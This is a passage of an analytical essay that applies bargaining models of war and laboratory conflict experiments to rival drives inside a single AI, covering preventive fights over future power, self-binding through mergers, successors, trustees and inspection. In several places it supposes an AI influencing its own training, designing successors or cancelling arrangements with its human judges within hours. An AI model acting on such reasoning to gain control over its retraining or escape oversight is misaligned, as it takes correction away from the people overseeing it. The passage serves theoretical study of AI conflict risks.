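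If defence takes a fixed amount of resources, growth next year does not change the comparison. A pool that is larger in every period, including this one, even favours peace. *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2005) found this with an extended version of the model, and also found that peace is more likely if a side has to win several battles to eliminate its rival. If B could defeat A only by influencing several rounds of training in a row, B would have to guard against A for longer and would have less reason to start a fight.

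### Does the size of the prize matter?

A bigger prize gives drives more reason to fight if a fight destroys a fixed amount. iiG's *Mutual Fears and Civil War*, a summary of a research project on conflict, describes Fearon's and Powell's models of failed bargaining as implying that bigger prizes give more reason to fight, without this condition. If a fight destroys 0.2 units whatever the pool is worth, the loss is a fifth of a pool of 1 but only a fiftieth of a pool of 10. The shift in power that patient drives can tolerate then falls from 0.25 to about 0.02. A drive that could take control by rewriting one file of instructions might destroy the same amount however large the pool was.

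If a fight destroys a fixed fraction of the pool, size by itself makes no difference. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2009), in *Economic Shocks and Civil War*, used this fact to test a popular explanation of why poor countries have more civil wars, which is that poor people give up less when they stop working to fight. In their model, two groups each produce an amount θ. A group that attacks first wins with a probability P of more than one half. It takes everything both groups have produced, except for a fraction c that the fighting destroys. If there were no future, each group would prefer peace as long as

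θ ≥ 2θP(1 − c)

The θ appears on both sides and cancels out. Poor groups lose less by fighting, but they also win less.

With a future, the condition for peace becomes

θ[1 − 2P(1 − c)] ≥ δ(PW − V)

Here W is the value of controlling everything from the next period on, V is the value to one group of continued peace, and δ is the discount factor. A country that is always poor has a low θ, but its W and V are lower in the same proportion, so permanent poverty does not make war more likely. A bad harvest lowers this year's θ but leaves W and V almost unchanged, so an attack sacrifices less now for almost the same future gain from victory.

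A drive that expects rapid growth is in a similar position to one in a bad year, because this year's pool is small compared with next year's. Suppose this year's pool is worth 1, next year's is worth G, and A and B each hold half. Whichever attacks first has a 0.6 probability of winning the whole pool in both years, and a fight destroys 40% of this year's pool but does no later damage. Peace is worth 0.5 + 0.5G to each drive, and attacking first is worth 0.36 + 0.6G, so attacking is better if G is above 1.4. Making both years' pools ten times as large would not change which option is better, because the ratio between the pools would stay the same.

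In a model by Powell where the amount to be divided varies randomly each period, the rising party is also more likely to fail to offer enough to prevent a fight when that amount is small.

The evidence from civil wars is disputed. In *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, Bazzi and Blattman examined whether changes in the prices of exported commodities lead to conflict. Some earlier studies had found that higher prices increased the risk, which would fit the idea that rebels fight to control a richer state, while others had found that higher prices greatly reduced it. Bazzi and Blattman found that these results depended on the measure of conflict, the sample and the statistical model, and warned that journals might be favouring striking findings. In *International Commodity Prices and Civil War Outbreak*, Ciccone (2018) used a larger dataset that Bazzi and Blattman had compiled and found that falling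 prices caused civil wars in sub-Saharan Africa, and since 1980 in other regions too. His result fits the prediction about bad years. It is weaker evidence about expected growth, because a fall in prices lowers present income and need not make anyone expect to be richer later.

Fear of the other side can make a fight more likely. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Mutual fear and civil war*, model parties that weigh the income they would lose by mobilising against the danger of being attacked. The 2009 paper adds that each side may have its own imperfect information about the state of the economy. A side that thinks conditions are only slightly bad may still attack, because it worries that the other side thinks they are worse. Drives with separate estimates of next year's growth could attack for a similar reason. If A's estimate were higher than B's, B might strike first only because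 it suspected this.

### Why a larger pool could keep the peace

Growth often makes a fight more destructive. A small AI with some savings could lose a tenth of them in a struggle and carry on. A large operation might depend on research skill to make its products and on public approval to sell them, so a victory for either drive could wreck half the business. This weakens A after growth, because A would gain little by fighting over something the fight would ruin.

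Suppose a fight now would destroy a tenth of the pool in both years, but a fight after growth would destroy a larger share of next year's pool. In the example where A's power rises from 0.5 to 0.8, B never fights early if the later loss is more than about 31%, because A could then credibly leave B at least as large a share of next year's pool as B could expect from fighting now. The effect is weaker if the drives split the savings from peace equally. With a later loss of 40%, B would then still fight early if G were above 4.2, compared with 2.5 if the later loss were a tenth.

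Drives with diminishing returns are also easier to satisfy when the pool is large. Suppose B needs one unit of computing time a year and has no use for more. If the pool grows tenfold, A can credibly leave B 2.8 units next year, so B has nothing to gain by fighting over the rest.

B does not need such a firm limit for this to work. Suppose B's value each year is the square root of the amount it receives, so that it needs four times as much computing time to do twice as well. In the example with equal drives, a fight is worth about 0.47(1 + √G) to B and the best credible peace is worth about 1 + 0.53√G, so B prefers peace however large G is. If A has the same diminishing returns, it will accept 58% of next year's pool rather than risk a fight, and can leave B with 42% instead of 28%. An extreme shift can still cause an early fight. If growth made A certain to win, B would fight when G was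 above about 11, compared with 1.6 without diminishing returns.

Other aims need a minimum amount of resources, which can make a drive more willing to fight. Suppose B cares only about a project that needs 2.5 units within one year, and the pool is going to triple. If B stays peaceful, it can expect at most 1 unit this year and 0.84 next year, which is too little to finish the project. If it fights now, it has an even chance of controlling 2.7 units next year and finishing. B therefore fights. If every unit were equally useful to B, the pool would have to grow by a factor of 3.2 before it would fight.

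All of this assumes that growth shifts power a lot, and Powell doubts that such large shifts are common. Countries can usually decide how much to spend on their armies, so a side that expects to fall behind can move resources into defence and offset part of its loss. Drive B might similarly use some of its present share to bring in work that more people will judge, which would give B more influence after the pool grows. That could keep the shift below the level that causes a fight.

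Power can change quickly where a small difference decides who is in charge. In a legislature, a few seats can turn a minority into a majority, and Powell says the best statistical evidence for his theory comes from American state politics. An AI in which only one drive acts at each step could be similar, since a slight advantage might give drive A control nearly all the time. Control would shift more gradually in an AI that averages its drives' preferences.

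A third party can also shift the balance of power. Fearon and Laitin studied a random sample of 30 of 139 civil wars and found that changes in foreign support for one side were associated with the end of the war. Most of these changes did not seem to result from the fighting itself. If an AI had a third drive, C, that usually worked against A, growth might lead C to favour the same actions as A. B's power could then fall sharply even if A had gained no influence. Powell considers it an open question how often shifting power causes conflict in practice.

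### When growth is accepted, bought, blocked or preceded by a fight

The result depends on how much the pool grows and on what B can do. In the table, a fight destroys a tenth of the pool in both years, every unit is equally useful to the drives, and the pool is certain to grow after a fight. "Equal drives" means A's power rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

| What happens to growth | When it happens | Example |
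|---|---|---|
| B accepts it without payment | B can veto growth but cannot win lasting control, and its smaller share of the larger pool is worth at least as much as its present share | Equal drives, with G of at least 2.2 |
| A buys B's agreement | B would otherwise veto growth or fight, and A can give it enough of this year's pool to change its mind | Equal drives, with G between 1 and 2.2 if B can only veto, or between 1 and 3.2 if B can fight |
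| B blocks it | B can veto growth but cannot win lasting control, and A has too little to offer this year or cannot make the payment and the growth happen together | A's power rises from 0.1 to 0.9, with G below 5.1 |
| B fights first | B can win lasting control, and G[Δ(1 − d) − d] is greater than p + d(1 − p) | Equal drives, with G above 3.2 |

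## Do people fight over expected shifts in power?

The conditions for an early fight assume that the parties calculate correctly and act on the result. Researchers have tested similar conditions by paying students to play bargaining games. The students respond to the incentives, but much less sharply than the theory predicts. Some of their reasons may not apply to an AI's drives.

### A longer future after a shift in power

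Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, turned Fearon's model of preventive war into a game for 72 students. In each period, two anonymous players divide a prize worth 1 point. The rising player proposes a division, and the declining player accepts it or fights. If they fight, each loses 0.2 points, and a computer draws a winner, who receives the whole prize from then on. The rising player's chance of winning is 0.3 in the first period and 0.7 in every later one. After each period, the game continues with a fixed probability, which serves as the discount factor δ. This probability was 0.7 for half the students and 0.3 for the other half.

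When δ is 0.7, the game lasts 3.3 periods on average, and the declining player can expect 0.7 × 3.33 − 0.2 = 2.13 points from fighting at once. If the rising player gives up the whole first prize and later offers just enough to prevent a fight, the declining player gets only 1.56, so no offer can keep the peace. When δ is 0.3, fighting is worth 0.80 and peace is worth up to 1.07, so an offer of about 0.73 in the first period is enough to prevent a fight.

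The reasoning is the same as in the inefficiency condition, except that players who fight lose a fixed amount instead of a fraction of the prize. Together they lose 0.4 points, which is 12% of everything they expect to divide when δ is 0.7 and 28% when it is 0.3. A longer future makes fighting more attractive because the declining player stays weak for longer and the loss from fighting is smaller compared with what the winner will collect.

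Each student played against 11 others, then repeated the series. In the second series, declining players rejected 63% of first-period offers when δ was 0.7 and 51% when it was 0.3, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The difference was much clearer for offers of at least 0.7, with 61% rejected when δ was 0.7 and 35% when it was 0.3 (p < 0.01).

If everyone had played as the model predicts, the rates would have been 100% and 0%. Part of the gap comes from the rising players, who offered an average of 0.63 in the second series when δ was 0.3, too little to make peace worthwhile. Declining players also had little money at stake in some decisions. A player who rejected 0.8 when δ was 0.3 lost only about 0.07 points, or seven cents. But accepting 0.8 when δ was 0.7 cost a player about 0.77 points, and declining players in that condition accepted 39% of offers of at least 0.7.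 Many people evidently did not see how much their later weakness would cost them.

The longer future made no visible difference to rejection rates until the students had played for a while. In the first series, the overall rates were 54% and 55%. Tingley also ran the game with a δ of 0.7 in an undergraduate course on game theory. Students who had heard the lecture on repeated games were 9% more likely to fight than those who had not, but the confidence interval ran from −5% to 25%.

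How far ahead a player looks also affects whether they fight. Tingley chose the numbers so that nobody should fight if the game could last at most two periods. In that shorter game, with a δ of 0.7, the declining player would get 0.99 from fighting and up to 1.07 from peace. A player who considers only the next period would therefore accept a good offer that a more far-sighted player would refuse.

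However, Tingley varied only the chance that play would continue, and power shifted by the same amount in both groups. In theory, a longer future should not cause fights if power stays constant. But students might have fought more often simply because they noticed that a fight would lose them little compared with the total prize, without considering that their power would decline. Ruling this out requires an experiment that varies the shift in power.

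### Fighting between equals

In a second type of game, neither player expects to become weaker. *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) tested Garfinkel and Skaperdas's earlier idea that two equals may fight to end the cost of guarding against each other.

In their model, two sides compete for a prize in every period, and each must pay for arms to keep its position. If they fight, part of one period's prize is lost. The winner keeps every later prize and no longer needs arms. Let E be what the two sides together spend on arms in a period, and L what a fight destroys. The expected number of later periods is δ/(1 − δ), so the sides do better to fight if

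Eδ/(1 − δ) > L

which is the same as δ > L/(L + E).

In the experiment, the prize was 100 points, each player paid 30 for arms, and a fight destroyed 30. With these values, the formula gives a critical δ of one-third. Each pair of players chose once, at the start, between an even split and a fight, and they fought if either player chose to. The instructions called the options "split" and "flip" so that the language of war would not influence the players.

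| Chance of another period | Expected points per player from splitting | Expected points per player from fighting | Players who chose to fight | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

The 72 students, from the University of California, Los Angeles, clearly fought more when the game could continue. The effect appeared whether the chance of continuing (δ) rose or fell over the session. But raising δ from 0.5 to 0.75 made no significant difference overall, although it increased the advantage of fighting from 38% to 94% of the value of a split. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that dislike of risk may explain some choices. A player who fought when δ was 0.75 could expect 340 points after winning but lost 30 points after losing.

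Only 39 of the 72 students behaved as the model predicts, fighting more often at both higher values of δ than at zero. Afterwards, 52 students could explain why a longer future had made them more likely to fight, and 35 of them had behaved as predicted, compared with 4 of the other 20. The students may have worked out their explanations after playing, but the result fits Tingley's finding that people need to understand the game before its incentives affect them.

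Peace also required both players to choose it. When there was no future, players chose to fight only 27% of the time, yet about half of the pairs fought. If an AI had ten drives and each independently started a fight with a probability of 5%, the chance of at least one fight would be 40%. Drives that share a planner would not act independently, and a single drive might be too weak to start a fight, so this example only illustrates how judging the risk by the average drive can underestimate it.

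This game is a poor test of bargaining because the players could choose only a fixed split or a fight. At the higher values of δ, they were in effect choosing between a safe option and a gamble that gave both of them more on average. With a δ of 0.75, a pair could expect 160 points from armed peace and 310 from a fight. They could have expected 400 if they had given up their arms, but the rules did not allow it.

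Side payments would not have helped, because the players had only 160 points to divide under armed peace, while fighting was worth 310 to them together. McBride and Skaperdas stress that this differs from models of declining power, where a rising drive can sometimes keep the peace by borrowing against its future share. If two drives are wasting resources guarding against each other, they need a way to stop, which a loan does not provide.

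In the model's appendix, the two sides choose how much to arm. They arm more when the future is longer, because the winner's reward is larger. In one example, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles spending on arms. Similarly, drives that expect a lasting rivalry could each hold back more of the pool as a reserve, which would make a decisive fight more tempting even if the balance of power between them never changed.

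### When stronger weapons make fights more destructive

In McBride and Skaperdas's game, a fight destroys the same amount no matter how heavily armed the players are. Smith, Houser and colleagues (2014) objected in *The Costs of Conflict* that a war with tanks destroys more than a fistfight, and changed the game to allow for this.

The participants were 108 students at George Mason University. Each player bought between zero and five units of arms, saw what the other had bought, and then chose to cooperate or fight. The prize was 100 experimental dollars per round, and the chance of another round was always 0.75. Players who cooperated divided the prize in proportion to their arms and kept paying for them. In one version of the game, a fight permanently reduced the prize by 10 experimental dollars. In the other, it reduced the prize by 10 for every unit of arms that either player had bought.

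When a unit of arms cost 10, players chose to fight 72.4% of the time when damage was fixed and 37.5% of the time when it depended on arms. The share of players who chose to fight at every opportunity fell from 44% to 12%.

This result limits where McBride and Skaperdas's finding applies, but does not contradict it. The comparison changed both the amount of damage and what the damage depended on. Players in the second version bought about three units each, so a typical fight would have destroyed about 60% of the prize instead of 10%, and McBride and Skaperdas's formula also predicts fewer fights when L is larger. Smith and colleagues kept the chance of another round fixed, so they did not retest whether a longer future leads to more conflict. Their version with fixed damage came close to repeating the earlier result: players chose to fight 72% of the time, compared with 66% in the earlier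 study at the same chance of continuing.

When damage depended on arms, raising the price of arms from 10 to 30 also increased the rate of fighting, from 37.5% to 55%. Over an average game of four rounds, each unit of arms destroys 40 if there is a fight. Keeping that unit for the three rounds after the first costs 30 at the lower price and 90 at the higher one, so peace is cheaper only at the lower price. When damage was fixed, the price made almost no difference. The higher price also produced many losses, which the experimenters rounded up to zero. This protected players who gambled and lost, so it may have encouraged some of the extra fighting.

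Whether drives' defences discourage fighting depends on whether they would also make a fight more destructive. Duplicate records protect a drive without damaging anything, so they use up resources in peacetime but don't make a fight worse. An ability to trigger retraining that weakens the AI's skills is more like a stock of tanks, because using it would do damage. If each drive had this ability and the others knew it, a fight could ruin most of the pool, so they would all have good reason to avoid one.

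### Separating the shift from other causes

Two studies come closer to making the comparison that Tingley's experiment lacks. In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2015) designed laboratory games to separate the effects of the commitment problem from those of private information. The commitment problem sharply increased the rate of conflict. When power was going to shift, adding private information made no significant difference to that rate.

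The lack of a significant effect from private information supports Powell's argument that better information would not prevent many of these conflicts, but it does not show that private information has no effect. In these games, one side already had a reason to fight, so private information could still cause conflict where power is stable.

Quek also examined Japan's decisions on the eve of the Pacific War to see whether the mechanism was realistic. Historical cases are useful because student games leave out nearly everything else that influences a government, but historical cases can't isolate one cause. Tingley points out that political scientists have had great difficulty measuring how much leaders care about the future, which an experimenter can set directly.

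Abbink, Dong and Huang (2023), in *Preventive wars*, varied the size of the power shift in a game where the rising player makes an offer in each of two stages and the declining player accepts or fights. Players fought fewer preventive wars when power shifted less, and also when the rising player could commit to a later offer. Both changes should reduce fighting if players fight because of what they expect to happen later. Together with Quek's result, these findings make it likely that the fights in Tingley's game had something to do with the shift.

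High costs of fighting almost eliminated preventive wars when the rising player's first offer was large enough. This fits the condition for an early fight.

Communication also reduced preventive wars, which is harder to explain with the theory, because a declining player should ignore a promise that isn't binding. People may keep promises because they dislike lying, and others may trust them for that reason. An AI's drives would not behave this way unless training had made them do so.

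Repeated interaction also made preventive wars less common, while in Tingley's game a longer future made them more common. These findings can both be right, because the loser of a fight in Tingley's game gets nothing for the rest of the game and cannot retaliate. Repetition is more likely to keep the peace when both sides survive a fight and can reward or punish each other later. Drives that take turns controlling an AI might be in this position as long as neither can remove the other. If one could permanently remove the other through retraining or a successor, a long future would give it more reason to attack.

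### When the prize can grow

The prize never grows in Tingley's game or in McBride and Skaperdas's. Dong and Huang (2026) planned an experiment in *Pre-Analysis Plan* that is closer to a growing pool. In it, economic integration between two players increases the total they can divide but also speeds up the shift in power. The declining player may be able to use sanctions to slow the shift.

The researchers predicted that a medium level of integration would lead to preventive war, because power would shift a lot and sanctions would be weak. They expected high integration to bring peace, because the threat of severe sanctions would restrain the rising player. In some treatments, the players would choose the level of integration themselves, which resembles a drive's choice when it can block growth. These treatments would show whether people give up a larger total to avoid becoming weaker.

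If the prediction about high integration is correct, growth that makes drives depend on each other could be safer than moderate growth that does not. Suppose drive A's research brings in money only if drive B makes the results presentable. B could then respond to a smaller share by withholding its help, and this threat would become stronger as the business grew. The threat would fail if A could buy the same help elsewhere.

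Outside the laboratory, evidence on larger prizes comes largely from changes in commodity prices, and the studies by Bazzi and Blattman and by Ciccone disagree about what such changes do. The effect of a price change can depend on whether the income requires labour or can be seized by an armed group. Coffee farms need many workers, so when the price of coffee rises, workers earn more and lose more by leaving the fields to fight. An oil field needs few workers, and whoever controls it can take most of the revenue, so a higher oil price mainly increases the reward for winning. A study that combines the two could find an effect in either direction, or none. Ciccone's finding that falling prices caused civil wars would make sense if lost earnings mattered more than the value of what rebels could seize.

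An AI's pool can also grow in either way. Suppose it has 4 units of savings and earns 1 unit a year from work that needs both of its drives. A fight would stop the work for a year but leave the savings intact, so it would destroy a fifth of that year's pool. If the savings grow to 9 units, the pool doubles and a fight destroys only a tenth of it, so fighting becomes more attractive. If yearly earnings grow to 6 units instead, the pool also doubles, but a fight destroys 60% of it, so fighting becomes much less attractive.

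### From players to drives

The incentives in these games come from the payoffs, so they would apply to any parties that can compare a deal with a fight and act on the result. Tingley notes that his predictions do not rely on spite, concern for fairness or a wish to build a reputation. The differences between treatments are therefore better evidence about drives than the rates of conflict. For example, players in Tingley's experiment almost always refused offers below half, whatever the chance of continuing, and some of these refusals may reflect a human sense of fairness that a drive might not share.

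Players in these games also knew that the shift would come and knew the exact chance of winning before and after it, whereas a drive would have to rely on a forecast that might be wrong. Bismarck, whom Tingley quotes, grew wary of fighting on such forecasts and compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death". More importantly, the software guaranteed that a victory would last. In Tingley's game, a player who won the draw received every later prize. Drives have no such guarantee, and without one many of the fights in these games would not have been worth starting.

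Learning could make drives fight more or less often than the students did. The students responded more strongly to the incentives after many rounds, but a drive might get only one chance to take lasting control, and training is unlikely to have given it practice. A capable planner might not need practice, because it could work out the value of fighting in advance, which few of the students seem to have done. Its choices might then come closer to the theory's all-or-nothing predictions.

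The players were also separate people who could not read or alter one another. If one drive could weaken another a little at a time, it might never have to risk everything in a single fight, and its rival might have no clear moment to respond. If drives could see each other's intentions through a shared planner, they would have less reason to fear a surprise attack. But the declining player's problem in Tingley's game would remain, because A's intentions may change once it is more powerful.

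## Could the drives of one AI bind themselves to a division?

States fight over shifts in power partly because no court can hold them to a promise. An AI that can rewrite its own goals or design its successor might not need a court, because its drives could agree on a division and then remove their own ability to break it. Drive B would then have no reason to block growth or fight early. This possibility is the most serious objection to applying the bargaining theory of war to drives.

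A *binding device* is anything that penalizes breaking a promise between drives or makes it impossible. In the earlier example, the pool grows tenfold, A's power rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and a fight destroys a tenth of the pool in both years. Each drive can expect 4.95 units from fighting now, but would get 5.5 from an even split of both years' pools. After growth, however, A could expect 7.2 units from a fight and only 5 from the split. To keep A to the split, a device would have to penalize A by at least 2.2 units for breaking it.

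A weaker device is enough if A gives B as much as it can in advance. After handing over all of this year's pool, A needs to promise B only 3.95 of next year's 10 units. A keeps 6.05, so the device only has to make A lose 1.15 units for breaking the promise, or about 12% of next year's pool. Setting up the device must also destroy less than the fight it prevents. If it would destroy more than a tenth of the pool, both drives would do better to fight.

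### A contract between committee members

*Why Not Subagents?* argues that the members of a committee have good reason to bind themselves. In it, John Wentworth retracts part of his earlier post *Why Subagents?*, which treated a committee with vetoes as stable. His example is two people, John and David, who share a pizza and sometimes get the chance to swap it for another.

| Topping | Value to John | Value to David |
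|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David swap pizzas only if both prefer the new one. John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. But both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, and the two swaps together would take them from mushroom to pepperoni. So before any offers arrive, they sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on the first swap and David gives up his on the second. The pair now act on a single ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

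This contract can hurt one of them if some offers are more common than others. Suppose the pair start with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, and get at most one offer. They are offered anchovy 20% of the time when they have mushroom, and pepperoni 60% of the time when they have anchovy. If both always gave up their vetoes, David's expected value would fall from 2.0 to 1.9. The post's solution is to randomise the contract. If John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability one-third, the pair end up with anchovy as often as before, but in a tenth of all cases they have pepperoni instead of mushroom, which raises each one's expected value by 0.1.

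The same kind of contract works whenever a group prefers one outcome to another but cannot rank either against some third outcome. The group can keep improving its position with such contracts until no such gaps remain, and it then behaves as if it maximises one utility function. If an AI's drives did the same, the committee would become something like a fixed sum, and B would not face a later renegotiation.

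The post presents this argument as intuitive rather than rigorous. It assumes that the members can sign any contract, that they agree about which offers are likely, and that bargaining does not break down.

A commitment problem exists only when the first of these assumptions is false. Suppose the draw requires David to give up his veto, and an offer of pepperoni arrives while the pair have anchovy. David loses by accepting, so he will block the swap if he still can. John foresees this and keeps his own veto, so the contract never takes effect. The pizza example shows how much the members could gain from a binding contract. That gain gives them a motive to look for a way to bind themselves, but the example doesn't provide one.

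Wentworth points out that an outsider could earn a share of the gains by arranging such contracts. A planner shared by both drives could do part of this job by working out terms that suit them. It would also have to keep enforcing those terms after growth, when the drive in control would prefer that it stop.

### Can foresight replace the contract?

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, replies that the loss comes from short-sighted use of the veto, not from the gaps in the group's preferences. An agent with the same two rankings could look ahead and reject a plan only if another available plan is better by both. If it has mushroom and knows that it can get anchovy and then pepperoni, it will make at least the first swap, even though it still has no overall ranking of mushroom against anchovy. An agent that cannot look ahead will miss the pepperoni, but it won't know what it missed, so it has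 no reason to change its preferences.

Thornley hopes to make AIs that accept shutdown by giving them preferences with gaps, so that they do not favour shutdown or continued operation strongly enough to sacrifice anything for it. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* supports this approach by stating formal conditions under which an agent with such gaps can avoid sequences of actions that foreseeably leave it worse off.

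Who controls the second swap matters more for drives than whether the gaps close. Foresight helps Thornley's agent because the same agent makes both swaps. If John and David act separately, David can accept the anchovy and then veto the pepperoni, so John refuses the anchovy. Growing a pool and then dividing it has the same structure. B takes a risk by letting the pool grow, and the plan works only if A later gives up something it could keep.

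### Merging into one goal

The AI could bind A and B most thoroughly by replacing them with a single goal, a weighted sum of the two. If this worked, no separate drive would be left to break the promise. The merged AI would judge any proposed change to the weights by its current weights, so a change would usually look like a loss.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an advanced AI might rewrite its goals for a similar reason, to become better at bargaining, making promises and resisting blackmail. They are discussing dealings between separate agents, and they note that the AI's goals would have to be at least partly observable. The same condition applies to drives, because a merger gives B no security if B cannot check it.

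The main danger in a merger is the transition. Suppose the merger takes ten rounds of training, and B's separate influence fades faster than A's. Halfway through, A might be strong enough to stop the merger and keep its advantage. If B expects this, it will not agree to begin. Retraining can also damage skills that both drives need. In the tenfold example, the drives should accept a merger only if its chance of ruining the AI is below about 10%.

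Ordinary training might merge the drives without their agreement. If A and B waste effort obstructing each other in training tasks, training that rewards results should favour changes that reduce the waste. But training can correct only conflicts that affect results during training, which would not include a dispute over a pool ten times larger than any the AI has managed.

### A deal that shifts weight by design

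Fixed weights are not always the best deal for the drives. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties who jointly own a machine and disagree about what will happen. He asks which policies are efficient, meaning that no other policy would be better for both parties, each judging by its own beliefs. Every efficient policy gives party j a weight proportional to

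wⱼ × Pⱼ(observations so far)

where wⱼ is the party's initial weight and Pⱼ is the probability it had assigned to what the machine has observed, given the machine's actions. Weight therefore moves towards the party that predicts better.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Half a cake is worth 20 to each of them and a whole cake 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No fixed pair of weights on their utilities can produce this policy. With roughly equal weights the robot always splits the cake, and with very unequal weights it always gives the whole cake to the same person.

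Over time, a small difference in forecasting accuracy can shift a lot of weight. Suppose drives A and B start with equal weights, and each month A assigns a probability of 0.6 to what actually happens, while B assigns it 0.5. After ten months, A has 86% of the weight. B agreed to this arrangement because its own forecasts led it to expect to gain weight. Now that it has lost weight instead, it has a reason to back out.

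An efficient deal between drives may thus include the kind of shift in influence it was supposed to prevent. Weight in the deal is not the same as power, but a drive with more weight governs more of the AI's behaviour, which may give it more opportunities to affect the AI's training. A deal that includes such a shift needs a stronger binding device than a fixed division does.

The problem disappears if the drives share a planner and therefore its forecasts, because Critch shows that the efficient weights then stay constant. His result does not determine the initial weights, since a policy that serves only one party counts as efficient. Parties might also misreport their beliefs to get better terms, and drives with separate forecasts could do the same.

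### Building a successor

*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) suggests that two AIs could make a treaty credible by building a successor whose goal is to carry it out. A and B could do the same within one AI by designing a new system with agreed weights and giving it the pool. This avoids the dangers of a half-finished merger, because the old AI can stay unchanged until the new one is ready.

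It requires an AI that can give its successor exactly the goals it chooses, and a way for B to check the design. If A does most of the research, A may be the only drive able to recognise a bias in A's favour. The risk of accidents can also make a fight worth more than a division. If one attempt in five goes wrong, an even split in the tenfold example would be worth 0.5 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.5 units to each drive, which is less than the 4.95 that each can expect from a fight.

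The handover also has risks. If the old AI keeps running, A might use it to take the pool back. If it shuts down first, nobody is left to correct a mistake in the successor.

### Dividing the pool in advance

The drives could put part of the pool out of reach without changing the AI's goals. An outside trustee could hold B's share and release it only for purposes B specified. To cover resources that do not exist yet, the trustee could also hold a right to half of the AI's future income, as a shareholder does.

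This works only if the trustee can recognise B's purposes and stays independent no matter how rich the AI becomes. A could get around the arrangement by moving profitable work into a new business that the trustee has no claim on. Both drives may also earn less from separate budgets than from a common one, for example if A's research sells only when B makes it presentable.

The AI might instead make two copies of itself, train each to serve one drive, and run them on separate hardware. The drives would no longer compete for control of the same behaviour, but the copies would be separate agents, much like two states. If A's copy grew faster, B's copy would have the same reason as before to attack it early.

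### Inspecting each other

An AI can open itself to closer inspection than a government can. Clifton and colleagues suggest that AIs could make copies of themselves for their rivals to study. If full disclosure would expose a weakness, the copies could inspect each other and send back only the information needed to reach a deal. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023) that, under certain conditions, agents can reach efficient outcomes without a mediator if they can make both their commitments and their disclosures conditional.

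Drives have one advantage over two rival AIs. A and B are parts of the same network, so they don't have to worry about receiving a fake copy. But access to a network's numbers is not enough to know what the network will do. Clifton and colleagues warn that some agents may be so complex that the only way to learn how willing they are to fight is to run simulations that take a lot of computation.

Inspection alone also cannot solve a commitment problem, because A's intentions may change after A grows. Inspection helps if a mechanism that would stop A already exists, since B can then confirm that the mechanism works.

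### Growing in small steps

Dividing a shared pool in small steps can protect a deal without changing either drive's goals. Suppose the pool grows by one unit at a time, the drives spend half of each new unit on A's aim and half on B's as it arrives, and B can stop further growth at any point. If A keeps a whole unit for itself and B responds by stopping growth, A gains half a unit once but loses the half unit it would have received at every later step. If the chance of another step is always at least one-half, A can expect at least one more step on average, so keeping the deal is at least as good for A as breaking it.

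This works only while B keeps its ability to retaliate. If growth gradually removes that ability, small steps only delay the problem, and B may fight before it loses its veto. The arrangement also fails if both drives know which step will be the last. A would not share the last unit, so B would block that step. The step before it would then become the last one, and the same reasoning would apply back to the first step.

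### Limiting one's own future power

A rising party could also weaken itself. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why rising states do not prevent war by giving up some of their future strength. In his model, two states bargain over territory and over military resources, which affect only the odds of winning. If both states have full information, war never occurs in equilibrium, however large or rapid the shift in power would have been. Without the extra weapons, the rising state would gain nothing by demanding more, so it doesn't have to promise restraint.

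Chadefaux gives historical examples. After the First World War, Britain faced the prospect of the American navy overtaking its own. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of five countries and required the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1951 the European Coal and Steel Community put French and German heavy industry under a common authority. German industry could keep growing, but Germany could not easily use it to rearm without France noticing.

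In the tenfold example, if drive A hands over this year's pool, B prefers peace as long as A's power rises by no more than about 0.17, to 0.67 instead of 0.8. A gains by accepting this limit, because it then gets about 6.05 units next year, compared with the 4.95 it could expect if B attacked. A might limit itself by arranging for people to go on judging a fixed share of the AI's work, which would preserve situations in which B is strong. However, the limit has to be hard to reverse, as when a navy scraps battleships that would take years to replace. An AI might be able to cancel an arrangement with its judges within hours.

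Chadefaux also explains that such bargains can fail because a state cannot hand over its experience, knowledge or morale. He considers this a minor obstacle for states, since they win few wars with knowledge but no weapons, and a rising state can compensate by giving up more weapons. For an AI, skill may matter more than hardware. If A's strength comes from an ability used only in research, reducing that ability would also reduce what the AI can earn.

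Some sources of power, such as a country's first nuclear weapon, come in pieces too large to trade. Control over the AI's next round of training could be similar, unless the drives can divide the training material among themselves.

Money and territory create a different difficulty because they are valuable in themselves and also bring power. Fearon found that bargaining over such things stays peaceful if power changes smoothly with them. Chadefaux shows that peace can still fail when the two sides differ in patience. A declining state that cares about the future may demand a large share today to preserve its strength, and a rising state that cares mostly about the present may refuse. Computing time is also both useful and a source of influence, so a patient B and an A in a hurry to finish a proof could face the same problem.

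A state that disarms to reassure one neighbour becomes weaker against its other rivals, and in Chadefaux's model with three states this can make war the better choice. An AI whose drives agreed to keep its resources small would likewise be weaker against competing AIs.

Finally, a new government may not respect the limits that the old one accepted. Similarly, developers who retrain an AI could accidentally change A so that it no longer respects the division. B would then have to judge both what A will do and how the next round of training might change A.

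### How people bind themselves

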